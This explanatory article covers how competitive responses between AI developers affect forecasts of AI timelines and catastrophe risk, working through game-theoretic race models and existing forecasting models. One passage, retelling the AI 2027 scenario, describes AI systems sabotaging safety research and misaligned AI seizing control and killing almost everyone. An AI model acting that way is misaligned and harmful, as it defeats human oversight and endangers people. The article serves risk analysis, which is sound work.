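# Forecasting AI Development When Competing Developers Respond to Each Other

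## What it means to forecast AI as if there were one developer

A quantitative AI forecast estimates the year AI systems will reach some level of ability, how fast they will improve afterwards, the chance of a catastrophe on the way, and the difference a law or an agreement would make. All of these estimates depend on what developers do. Developers are the companies and state projects building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. They decide how much to spend on computing power (compute), how much of that compute goes to research, and how long to test a model before using it.

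Many forecasters fix developers' decisions in advance, either by writing down one path for the whole industry or by imagining one planner in charge of it. Race models instead begin with a game in which each developer chooses speed or safety and gains from being ahead, so each choice depends on what the others do or seem likely to do. Even with identical assumptions about the technology, forecasts from the two approaches can differ by a factor of two, for reasons that basic algebra can show.

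### What comes out of a forecast

Dates are the best-known output of these forecasts. AI Futures Project, a group that publishes regular forecasts, tracks a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028, meaning he now thought it equally likely to come before or after mid 2028. A median is one point in a probability distribution. In the second-quarter update, a colleague of his thought the group's model was overconfident in giving a 70 percent chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030, and lowered the estimate to 60 percent.

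The takeoff period is the time from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that AI Futures Project's published medians for this period range from 9 to 18 months, while the 90th percentiles are much longer, from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Forecasts of how a policy would affect risk usually give two numbers, the chance of catastrophe with the policy and the chance without it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which takeoff takes 1.5 years at full speed and the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent. If outside assessors estimated each developer's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to around 40 percent. The group offers these figures as an illustration and stresses how unsure it is of them, but policymakers usually want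 estimates in this form.

### Behaviour fixed in advance

In a single-actor forecast, developers' behaviour follows a fixed path or one planner's choice, and does not depend on rivals. The fixed path can be a simple assumption, such as "spending grows by half every year", or a condition on the whole forecast. For example, AI Futures Project now states that its dates hold if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it. The group admits that it was unclear about this before. Its supplementary notes implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed the opposite.

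A forecast can reasonably assume that developers go as fast as they can. Competing developers may well do so, and then the conditional forecast matches the unconditional one. But because the forecast assumes how developers behave, its dates can't show whether a developer would slow down if its main rival did.

Forecasting AI as if there were one developer leaves out strategic responses, which are changes in one developer's speed, spending or safety effort caused by what a rival does or is expected to do. These responses are easy to overlook because much of the uncertainty about AI looks technical. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. They say shortages of data or energy could slow progress, while AI systems that speed up AI research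 could accelerate it. They also note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment, and call this a bet on computing power. Developers can increase or withdraw that investment after seeing what a rival has done.

Past responses still enter a forecast indirectly. If developers have been matching each other's budgets for years, a trend line through those budgets already reflects the matching, and extending it for another year may do no harm. But if a new law, a sudden lead or a developer running out of money disturbs the pattern, the line reflects responses to a situation that no longer exists. People who ask for forecasts of policy effects want to know what such a disturbance would do, so I expect a fixed path to be most misleading there.

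The main US developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Gan records that all five and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, that September. Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on the composite benchmark that AI Futures Project uses.

### Best response and Nash equilibrium

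Suppose, using invented numbers, that developer 1's most profitable budget is $20 billion plus 50 cents for every dollar developer 2 spends, perhaps because customers leave a developer that falls behind. This budget is developer 1's best response, the choice that serves a developer best given what the others do. If developer 2 spends $60 billion, developer 1's best response is 20 + 30 = $50 billion. If developer 2 spends nothing, it is $20 billion. The same rule applies to developer 2, with the roles reversed.

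If the developers react to each other, their budgets converge to 40 each. Developer 2 starts at 60, so developer 1 spends 50. Developer 2 then does best with 45, and developer 1 does best with 42.5 in response. The budgets stop changing at 40 because 20 plus half of 40 is 40. This pair of budgets is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone.

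According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, an equilibrium requires that each player act optimally given its beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs be correct. The second condition is hard for developers to meet when they keep their best models private. An equilibrium is also not necessarily a good outcome, since both developers might prefer that each spend 20, but neither can get there by cutting only its own budget. The same logic can apply to safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams gradually reduce their precautions in response to one another until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

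### Ten billion dollars

Suppose developer 1 raises its spending by $10 billion for a reason unrelated to its rival, such as finding a new investor. Each developer changes its own spending by *b* dollars when the other adds one dollar, and *b* is 0.5 in the example so far.

Developer 2 sees the extra 10 and adds 5. Developer 1 sees the extra 5 and adds 2.5 on top of its original 10. Developer 2 adds 1.25, developer 1 adds 0.625, and the steps soon become too small to matter. Developer 1 ends up 13.3 higher and developer 2 ends up 6.7 higher, which makes 20 in all. One can skip the rounds by solving two equations, one for each developer's total change:

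*x*₁ = 10 + *b* *x*₂ and *x*₂ = *b* *x*₁

These give *x*₁ = 10/(1 − *b*²) and *x*₂ = 10*b*/(1 − *b*²), and the two together come to 10/(1 − *b*).

A rival that sees the leader pull away may instead decide that the race is no longer worth the money and cut its spending by 50 cents for each dollar the leader adds, so that *b* is −0.5. Developer 2 then cuts 5, developer 1 finds its position stronger and adds 2.5, developer 2 cuts another 1.25, and so on. Developer 1 again ends up 13.3 higher, but developer 2 ends up 6.7 lower, so the total rises by only 6.7.

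| Changes in $ billion, rounded | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Both together | Change in developer 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival held fixed (*b* = 0) | +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Rival matches (*b* = 0.5) | +13.3 | +6.7 | +20 | +6.7 |
| Rival loses heart (*b* = −0.5) | +13.3 | −6.7 | +6.7 | +20 |

A forecaster who holds behaviour fixed gets 10 in both cases, which is half the true figure when the rival matches and one and a half times the true figure when the rival is discouraged. Leaving out strategic responses can therefore bias a forecast in either direction. A forecaster who adds a bit to every number "because of competition" makes the error in the second case larger. Holding the rival fixed also gives a lead (last column) that is too large when the rival matches and too small when it is discouraged. This matters because whether a developer feels able to spend time on safety may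 depend more on its lead than on the industry's total.

A forecast that includes developer 2's first response but omits developer 1's response to it is still wrong. It gives 15 and 5 instead of 20 and 6.7.

The two kinds of error also differ in how bad they can get. As *b* goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, the total rise goes from 20 to 50 to 100, and at 1 the rounds never settle down. On the negative side the total never falls below 5, as long as *b* stays above −1. If rivals match each other closely, then, a small mistake about *b* produces an enormous mistake about spending. (Real developers have no constant *b*, of course. They run into limits on chips and cash long before they spend without bound.)

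### Which sign to expect

Economists call choices that reinforce each other strategic complements and choices that offset each other strategic substitutes, terms that come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. The paper studies ordinary companies that compete in more than one market, where a company's action in one market can change what its competitors do in another. Whether that change helps or hurts the company depends partly on whether the choices are complements or substitutes.

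When one AI developer slows down, it is far from obvious whether its rivals will slow down or speed up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the familiar worry that a rival will press ahead, but adds that rivalry can also produce mutual restraint when both sides want to avoid the same bad outcome. It also points to an older literature on research races in which the developer that falls behind gets discouraged. In Gan's race model, the response depends on the prize, which is what the winner gains beyond what all surviving developers keep. When one developer slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough relative to what survivors keep, and speed up if it is smaller.

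I think much informal argument about AI races treats *b* as both positive and negative. "They are speeding up, so we must" implies that it is positive, while "If we slow down, they will only go faster" implies that it is negative. Both can be true if developers respond differently to a rival's advance than to its restraint, but then that difference needs explaining. The weaker claim that a rival will carry on as before sets *b* to zero, which is the single-actor assumption.

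*Racing to Ruin*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows that the choice of shortcut affects the direction of the error. In its model, developers decide when to stop advancing a technology, and each advance raises the risk of a disaster that wipes out everybody's payoffs. If they see each other's moves immediately and everyone knows that everyone is rational, they stop no earlier than a monopolist would and no later than a developer that wrongly treats its rival's technology as frozen. A forecaster who models the industry as one planner therefore risks putting the stopping point too low, and one who models a single developer against a motionless rival risks putting it too high. When developers observe each other's stopping only after a delay, they can go beyond the upper limit.

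### Hazard, and how it becomes a probability

Spending adds up in an obvious way and risk does not. The hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year sums to 0.12, but the chance of a catastrophe in that year is about 11 percent, slightly less than 12, because December's risk only matters in worlds that got through November. In general, if the hazard over a period sums to *H*, the catastrophe probability is

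*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The correction is trivial at 1 percent a month but matters at higher rates. For the probability of catastrophe to reach 75 percent over an 18-month takeoff period, the monthly hazards have to sum to about 1.39, an average of 7.7 percent a month. Treating that sum as the probability would give an impossible 139 percent.

The formula applies to the sum of the separate developers' hazards. AI Futures Project translates its 40 percent figure into an average of roughly 1 percent a month, assuming three frontier developers. If that rate applies to each developer, the combined rate is 3 percent a month, and the cumulative probability reaches 40 percent in about 17 months.

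Strategic responses can change both the monthly hazard and the number of months it applies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects a hazard of 4 percent a month for 18 months. The cumulative hazard is 0.72, which gives a probability of 51 percent. If rivals respond to each other by speeding up, the period might shrink to 12 months. If speeding up also doubles the hazard to 8 percent a month, the probability rises to 62 percent. If it raises the hazard to only 5 percent, the probability falls to 45 percent, because the developers spend fewer months exposed. To tell whether the risk goes up or down, a forecaster who knows that rivals will speed up also needs to know how much this raises the monthly hazard.

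## How to find where a forecast holds developers' behaviour fixed

Forecasters rarely say when they have held developers' behaviour fixed. More often, the assumption is implicit in a spreadsheet column labelled "compute" or a growth rate fitted to past spending. A reader can find it in four steps.

1. List everything that goes into the forecast: starting values, time series, growth rates, fitted coefficients, and any condition on the whole, such as "if no government intervenes".
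2. Write down who chooses each input. Nobody chooses how quickly research ideas get harder to find, but a developer's management does choose its budget.
3. For each choice, ask whether the people making it would choose differently if a rival doubled its compute or stopped for six months. If they would, look for a formula that lets the input change. If there is none, the forecast holds behaviour fixed at that point.
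4. Change the input and see which outputs move. An input that hardly affects the result can stay fixed.

It helps to read the documentation before concluding that a response is missing, because modellers sometimes account for rivals or regulation in an optional setting, a footnote or an adjustment they make by hand after running the model.

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has published a model small enough to audit in a few lines. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), software improves at the rate

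*S*′ = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *S* is how efficiently the algorithms use compute, *C* is compute, *L* is human research labour and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so once AI has automated half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice the labour. The exponents describe how much extra people and extra compute help, and how quickly progress gets harder. Developers choose *L* and *C* but not the exponents. METR supplies *L* as a time series, and the equation doesn't determine *C* either. If a developer would hire 500 researchers after a rival's breakthrough, the forecast includes them only if the forecaster added them to *L* beforehand.

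A forecast can also vary an input while holding developers' behaviour fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a similar equation, in which algorithmic progress depends on research compute alone, to estimate how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. The equation gives the same answer for any two slowdowns with the same compute curve, whatever their causes. But a chip shortage slows every developer, whereas if one developer pauses, the others may hire its staff and buy the chips it no longer wants.

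### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a single developer, the leading AI project. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Research raises software efficiency, and the pace of research depends on coding labour, compute for experiments, and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and later the research itself, which speeds up further research.

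Developers choose at least three of the inputs, but none of the three depends on what a rival does. They are the leading project's compute, the size of its workforce, and how it divides compute between training, experiments and running AI coders.

The team projects the compute and the workforce in advance and calls these projections input time series. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement with readers' comments, compares the new model with its predecessor. With median parameters, the date for a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than Automated Coder, was about five years later in the new model, moving from January 2027 to December 2031. About one of those years came from projecting "slower growth in the leading AI project's compute amounts" and in its workforce. The date therefore depends on an assumption about how fast one developer will spend and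 hire.

The length of takeoff also depends on projected compute growth. A reader noticed that a small change to a parameter about coding ability lengthened the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four, although that parameter should matter only before takeoff begins. A member of the team suspected that the change had delayed the start of takeoff to a period when projected compute grows more slowly. Changing a different parameter to produce nearly the same start date gave the same takeoff length, four years and two months. The team member later added that the original change also affects how efficiently AI automates coding, but still guessed that compute growth mattered more.

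After an hour's conversation with two of the model's builders, the same reader described it as dividing compute in fixed percentages. The reader had earlier asked why the team didn't let the developer divide its compute optimally. A team member replied that "optimal" is hard to define. If the developer wants the best possible model at the end of the year, it should use all its compute for experiments and then, at some moment, switch all of it to training. The team member thought such deadlines unnatural. But a rival's expected release date is a deadline of this kind, so part of the difficulty comes from modelling the developer alone.

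In the documentation, the team expects that limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy may slow the growth of inputs, but these limits constrain what a developer can do and are not responses to a competitor. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. Eli Lifland moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because of possible model errors and data shortages. Kokotajlo said he didn't expect any company to get as far ahead as the leading developer in the group's earlier scenario, but the equations in the reader's summary have no term for a lead.

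The group's "technically feasible" condition explicitly leaves out regulation. In 2026 the group also began simulating the leading model's training run, partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce compute. A user can therefore reduce the leading project's compute and see it slow down, but has to work out separately what its competitors do in the meantime.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It has no fixed spending series, so an auditor who looks only for one would find nothing wrong. In the model, investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more work. Automation raises output, and the economy invests part of the extra output in AI. Spending also responds to the cost of expanding compute, to taxes and, with an optional setting, to what investors learn about how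 much compute automation requires.

Epoch AI solves the GATE model for "a benevolent social planner aiming to maximize the net present value of consumption". The planner sets saving and investment for everyone, weighing consumption now against consumption later, and has no rivals to respond to. Because investment drives compute, automation, output and the next round of investment, nearly every number GATE produces depends on the assumption of a single planner.

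Epoch AI chose a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures", and it lists "Omission of market structure and strategic behavior" among the model's limitations. It concedes that using a planner may give the wrong pace and pattern of AI progress, since real developers don't coordinate their investments for the public good. The model also can't represent how the number of competitors affects a developer's decision to hold a system back or release it early. It doesn't include prices, wages or interest rates, which would have made it easier to check against data.

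Users of GATE can model regulation by capping the size of training runs, taxing hardware or subsidising research. The model then computes the planner's best investment path under the new rule. In a real industry, a cap on large training runs would also narrow the gap between the largest developer and smaller ones whose runs were already well below the cap, and both might then change their plans. GATE leaves out this response because it has a single planner and no competing developers.

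One optional setting imitates an effect of having many firms by making the planner short-sighted, so that it ignores part of the benefit of research and invests too little. In this it resembles a developer that gains nothing when competitors profit from its ideas. Competition can also make developers spend too much, because each wants to reach the prize first. A user could imitate that with a subsidy, but would have to guess its size.

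Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and trusts the broad patterns more than the numbers. Even so, AI Futures Project's comparison of several methods gives 2034 as GATE's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) with median parameters. Anyone who quotes that date should also mention the planner.

### Davidson's investors "wake up"

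Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, is an older attempt to make investment depend on what AI can do. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. In the model, investment grows slowly until investors and developers "wake up" to AI's potential, once AI could automate 6 percent of tasks (one footnote has 3 percent). Annual growth in the labour and capital going into hardware research then jumps from about 4 to 17 percent, and annual growth in software research labour rises from about 20 to 25 percent. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run starts to triple every year until it reaches a ceiling.

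So the investors respond to the technology but not to each other. They all increase their investment at the same time and by the same amount. A real investor might invest early because a competitor had, or stay out because a competitor was already too far ahead.

Davidson's simplified calculation, done before he adds AI's own contribution to research, shows how much this matters. His best guess is that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, a gap of four orders of magnitude. Developers initially cover about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, because they are moving more of the world's chips into the largest run. Once they can't raise that share any further, they cover 0.4 a year. Crossing the whole gap takes them about eight years, compared with ten if they covered 0.4 a year throughout. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, it takes two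 or three years instead of five. How fast developers commit their chips therefore matters most when takeoff is short. Davidson attributes takeoffs of under a year mostly to a small gap with plenty of chips still to commit, and to AI having already automated much of the research.

The full model's median takeoff is 2.9 years, and its median date for full automation is 2043. The separate *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045. Both outputs depend on the investment rule. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model leaves out actors' incentives to invest and relies on "hacky assumptions" instead. His personal estimates also don't account for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of caution.

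Davidson does discuss competition qualitatively, and expects it to shorten deployment delays in strategically important fields. In his longer *Takeoff speeds report*, he argues that a faster takeoff would leave fewer important developers and make one of them more likely to gain a decisive advantage. A race model must also include the reverse effect, of competition on takeoff speed, which the investment rule leaves out.

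Since 2023, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project reports that with newer data his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Rivalry and customer demand may each explain part of the extra spending, but a model in which everyone invests together can't separate their effects.

### Why a trend may be enough

People who extrapolate trends can fairly reply to this kind of audit that the trend already includes the average effect of competition, so they don't need to know how large that effect is or whether it is positive.

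The reply is correct as far as it goes, as the two developers from the previous section show. Each spends some base amount plus *b* dollars for every dollar its rival spends. Suppose that each spent $40 billion in year 1 and $60 billion in year 2. That is growth of 50 percent, so a trend forecaster predicts $90 billion each in year 3, or 180 in total. Very different industries could have produced this record:

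- With *b* = 0.5, the base amounts were 20 and 30 and will be 45.
- With *b* = 0, they were 40 and 60 and will be 90.
- With *b* = −0.5, they were 60 and 90 and will be 135.

The trend forecaster correctly predicts 180 in every case. Adding strategic responses to the model doesn't improve the forecast here, and makes it less accurate if the estimate of *b* is bad.

AI Futures Project judges that extrapolating quantitative trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone. Its examples include Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 compared the growth of computing power with estimates of the brain's computing power and expected AGI in the late 2020s, without needing a theory of competition. However, Hans Moravec used the same method to predict AGI in 2010, and eleven years later changed his prediction to 2040.

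AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has, and wouldn't confidently extend its own benchmark trend by thirty years. The rule is based on a trend's age, not on what keeps it going.

### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued against using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. He argued that the fitted coefficients reflect what people found it best to do under the old policy, so they change when a new policy changes what is best. For instance, how much firms invest after a tax credit depends on whether they expect the credit to last. Lucas accepted that such equations could forecast well in the short run, but he argued that this success is no evidence that they can predict the effect of a change in policy.

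Suppose that in year 3 a regulator freezes developer 2's budget at $60 billion, or that developer 2 goes out of business.

| Total spending in year 3, $ billion | Nothing changes | Developer 2 frozen at 60 | Developer 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 0.5 | 180 | 135 | 45 |
| *b* = 0 | 180 | 150 | 90 |
| *b* = −0.5 | 180 | 165 | 135 |

Suppose developer 2's spending is frozen at 60. If *b* is 0.5, developer 1 spends 45 plus half of 60, which is 75, and the total is 135. If *b* is −0.5, developer 1 spends 135 minus half of 60, which is 105, and the total is 165. A trend forecaster who assumes developer 1 stays on its old path gets the figures in the middle row. If developer 2 leaves, that forecast is twice the true figure when *b* is 0.5 and two thirds of it when *b* is −0.5.

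More years of the same data wouldn't help, because every row would fit the data equally well. To learn *b*, a forecaster needs either cases in which one developer changed course for its own reasons and others then reacted, or a theory of what the developers want.

Extrapolating trends is therefore defensible over short periods in which the developers and their incentives stay the same. How short the period must be depends on how quickly developers can react. A developer that hears in March about a rival's new data centre can't open its own in April, so next quarter's compute is largely settled. Frequent updating also helps. AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts about every quarter, and each revision picks up responses that have already happened. But a legislator deciding on a bill needs to anticipate developers' responses.

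Several kinds of event can break a trend:

- **A merger** can greatly increase the leading project's compute even if the industry's total stays the same. It also removes a competitor that the others had been responding to. A forecaster who tracks only the leading project can enter the new compute figure, but will miss the change in how the remaining developers behave.
- **A new entrant** has to catch up, and may accept risks or losses that established developers wouldn't. The established developers may in turn expect a smaller chance of winning the prize.
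- **A pause** by one developer gives the others a chance to overtake it or a reason to relax. Data from years when everyone pressed ahead can't show which they would choose.
- **A safety rule** changes the cost of speed for the developers it covers and the opportunities of those it doesn't. It can even change behaviour before it takes effect, because developers that expect a limit on training runs next year have a reason to start large ones now.

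The critique also applies to coefficients that look purely technical, so step 2 of the audit is worth repeating for them. In the AI Futures Model, for example, the length of takeoff is sensitive to how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024. That growth partly reflects how readily research improved the algorithms of the day, and partly how much developers published and how freely staff moved between them. If a tighter race makes developers more secretive, the same research effort may produce slower progress at each of them, which a forecaster would miss by treating the 2024 growth rate as a fact about technology alone.

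### AI 2027, where the race is a story

Some forecasters make rivalry central to their forecasts but don't derive it. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story about a leading American developer called OpenBrain and its Chinese competition. Kokotajlo and Lifland stressed their uncertainty when they announced it, and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality".

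Lifland retells the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). In early 2027 OpenBrain's systems are close to automating coding. China, until then well behind, steals the trained model, and the race tightens. Later, OpenBrain staff see signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the warnings to the press. With China only a few months behind, a committee of government and company officials votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and misaligned AI systems effectively control everything by 2030 and kill almost everyone. In the other they slow down and switch to a safer approach, and the few months they can spare are enough.

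The theft and the vote are strategic responses, but the writers decided on them by judgement. Nothing in the story connects the size of the lead to the result of the vote, so a reader can't tell whether the committee would have chosen differently with China nine months behind. Readers can't work this out from the published forecasts either. According to Lifland, the team did its compute forecasts early and used them in the story. It finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when changing the plot to match would have been a lot of work, so these mostly explain the writers' reasoning.

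A single story also tends to contain too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 percent chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it, even though the chance of it happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52 percent. A rival's unexpected move can be such an event. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more surprises.

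Scenarios are good for suggesting which moves a race model ought to contain, such as theft, leaks and deals between governments. Writing one can also reveal what the writers believe about rivals. Lifland's team tried to write a good ending in which the leader slows down for longer than two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In effect, they were predicting that rivals wouldn't allow a longer slowdown, which is a claim about best responses that someone could state and test.

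The AI 2027 writers put limits on their scenario that fit the Lucas critique well. They set the start of a role-playing exercise based on it at April 2027 because that is the last period in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, but expected governments to consider extreme measures afterwards.

The five scenarios in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* assume no new UK government policy, so that officials can use them to test policies. An official who adds a policy to a scenario still has to decide how developers would react to it, and two officials may decide differently.

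## Calculating safety in a race with the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Officials who disagree about how developers would react to a policy can narrow the disagreement by writing down what the developers want and calculating what those goals would lead them to do. The simplest race model for this purpose is in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman issued as a technical report in 2013 and published in *AI and Society* in 2016. Readers can check its results by hand, and later researchers have extended it in several ways.

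### The game

In the model, *n* developers compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability *c*, which covers talent, money and whatever else helps it build quickly. The model draws each capability independently and at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each developer then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the system first.

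The system works as intended with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety. If it does, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other developer gets 1 − *e*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and everybody gets 0.

Suppose developer 1 has capability 1.2 and chooses safety 0.8, while developer 2 has capability 0.9 and chooses safety 0.3. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so developer 2, which is less capable and less careful, wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 70 percent. If *e* is 0.5, developer 2 can expect a payoff of 0.3 and developer 1 a payoff of 0.15.

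The variable *e* measures enmity between developers, from 0 to 1. At 0, developers don't care who builds the system as long as it is safe. At 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. At 0.4, they consider it 40 percent as bad, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains.

The enmity parameter, *e*, is what a developer loses if a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a catastrophe. Both losses are measured against winning safely itself. A developer can have a high *e* without disliking anybody, for example because losing the race would bankrupt it. If a developer expects a catastrophe to kill everyone, its *e* should be low even if it detests its rival.

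*Racing to the Precipice* treats catastrophe and defeat as equally bad when *e* is 1, which many people would call absurd. A forecaster who thinks catastrophe is worse can lower *e*. If catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing, *e* is 0.1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two governments, represents much the same belief by giving catastrophe a separate penalty that can exceed the benefit of a safe win.

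The maximum capability µ sets how much talent and resources matter compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 2, the strongest possible developer's lead over the weakest is twice what any developer could gain by dropping every precaution. When µ is 0.1, a developer can overcome almost any disadvantage by being slightly less careful.

### Safety when nobody knows any capability

In the first case, developers know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

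Since the developers all have the same information, we look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s*. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The number of rivals drops out of this expression. With more developers the top two tend to be closer together, but any one developer is less likely to be the runner-up, and the two effects cancel.
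- Each extra win raises its expected payoff from (1 − *e*)*s* to *s*, a gain of *es*. The total benefit is therefore ε × *es*/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its system is now less safe by ε. The cost is ε/*n*.

The developer is content to stay where it is when benefit and cost are equal, so *es*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = µ/(*en*)

If everyone's safety is higher than this level, developers gain more than they lose by cutting precautions, so they cut them. If it is lower, they do better by adding precautions. Safety can't exceed 1, so once µ reaches *en*, all developers choose total safety and the probability of catastrophe is zero.

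The developers stop cutting safety before it reaches zero because the prize is worth nothing to a winner that causes a catastrophe. They abandon all precautions only in the extreme case where µ is 0 and any difference in safety decides the race.

### Safety when each developer knows only its own capability

A developer that knows its own capability *x*, but not its rivals', can follow a rule that sets a level of safety for each value of *x*. It chooses the rule with the highest average payoff over the capabilities its rivals might have. When every developer's rule is the best one given the others' rules, the rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

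One candidate rule makes safety proportional to capability, *s*(*x*) = *x*/*d*, for some number *d* greater than 1. Under this rule, more capable developers have higher scores even though they choose more safety, so the most capable one always wins. A developer with capability *x* therefore wins with probability (*x*/µ)^(*n* − 1), the probability that all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable.

If it lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable. A rival's score rises by only 1 − 1/*d* for each unit of capability, so the developer can now beat rivals up to ε*d*/(*d* − 1) above it. The chance that its strongest rival lies in this narrow band is

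(*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2)/µ^(*n* − 1) × ε*d*/(*d* − 1)

As before, each extra win is worth *e* times the level of safety, here *ex*/*d*. The cost is ε times the probability that the developer was going to win anyway, (*x*/µ)^(*n* − 1). When benefit equals cost, nearly everything cancels and leaves *e*(*n* − 1) = *d* − 1. So *d* is *en* − *e* + 1, and

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a developer facing one rival chooses safety equal to half its capability, and a developer facing four rivals chooses a fifth.

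### Safety when everyone knows everything

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up matters, because anyone further back would have to cut even more safety to win.

Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting therefore pays only if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *es* > Δ. The leader can prevent it by choosing the highest safety that leaves the runner-up no reason to undercut:

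*s* = Δ/*e*

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

The 2013 paper doesn't give the runner-up's safety level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it from a more general model as (1 − *e*) times the leader's. For example, if the leader is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the runner-up chooses 0.3. Their scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie. If the leader were any more careful, it would lose. The runner-up gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing, and would get slightly less by cutting its safety further and winning.

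When *e* is 1, the runner-up takes no precautions. This does no direct harm in the model, because only the winner can cause a catastrophe, but it forces the leader to take fewer precautions.

### From safety to risk

The catastrophe probability is the average of 1 minus the winner's safety over all possible capabilities. With private information, the winner is the most capable of the *n* developers, and its capability averages µ*n*/(*n* + 1). With public information, the winner's safety depends on the gap in capability between the top two developers, which averages µ/(*n* + 1). The longer expressions below account for winners that have reached total safety.

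| What developers know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Own capability *x* | *x*/*d*, with *d* = *en* − *e* + 1 | 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)*d*) if µ < *d*; otherwise *d*^*n*/((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |
| All capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise add (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |

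With µ at 2, these formulas give the following catastrophe probabilities:

| Percent, µ = 2 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, *e* = 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Five developers, *e* = 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| Two developers, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Five developers, *e* = 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |

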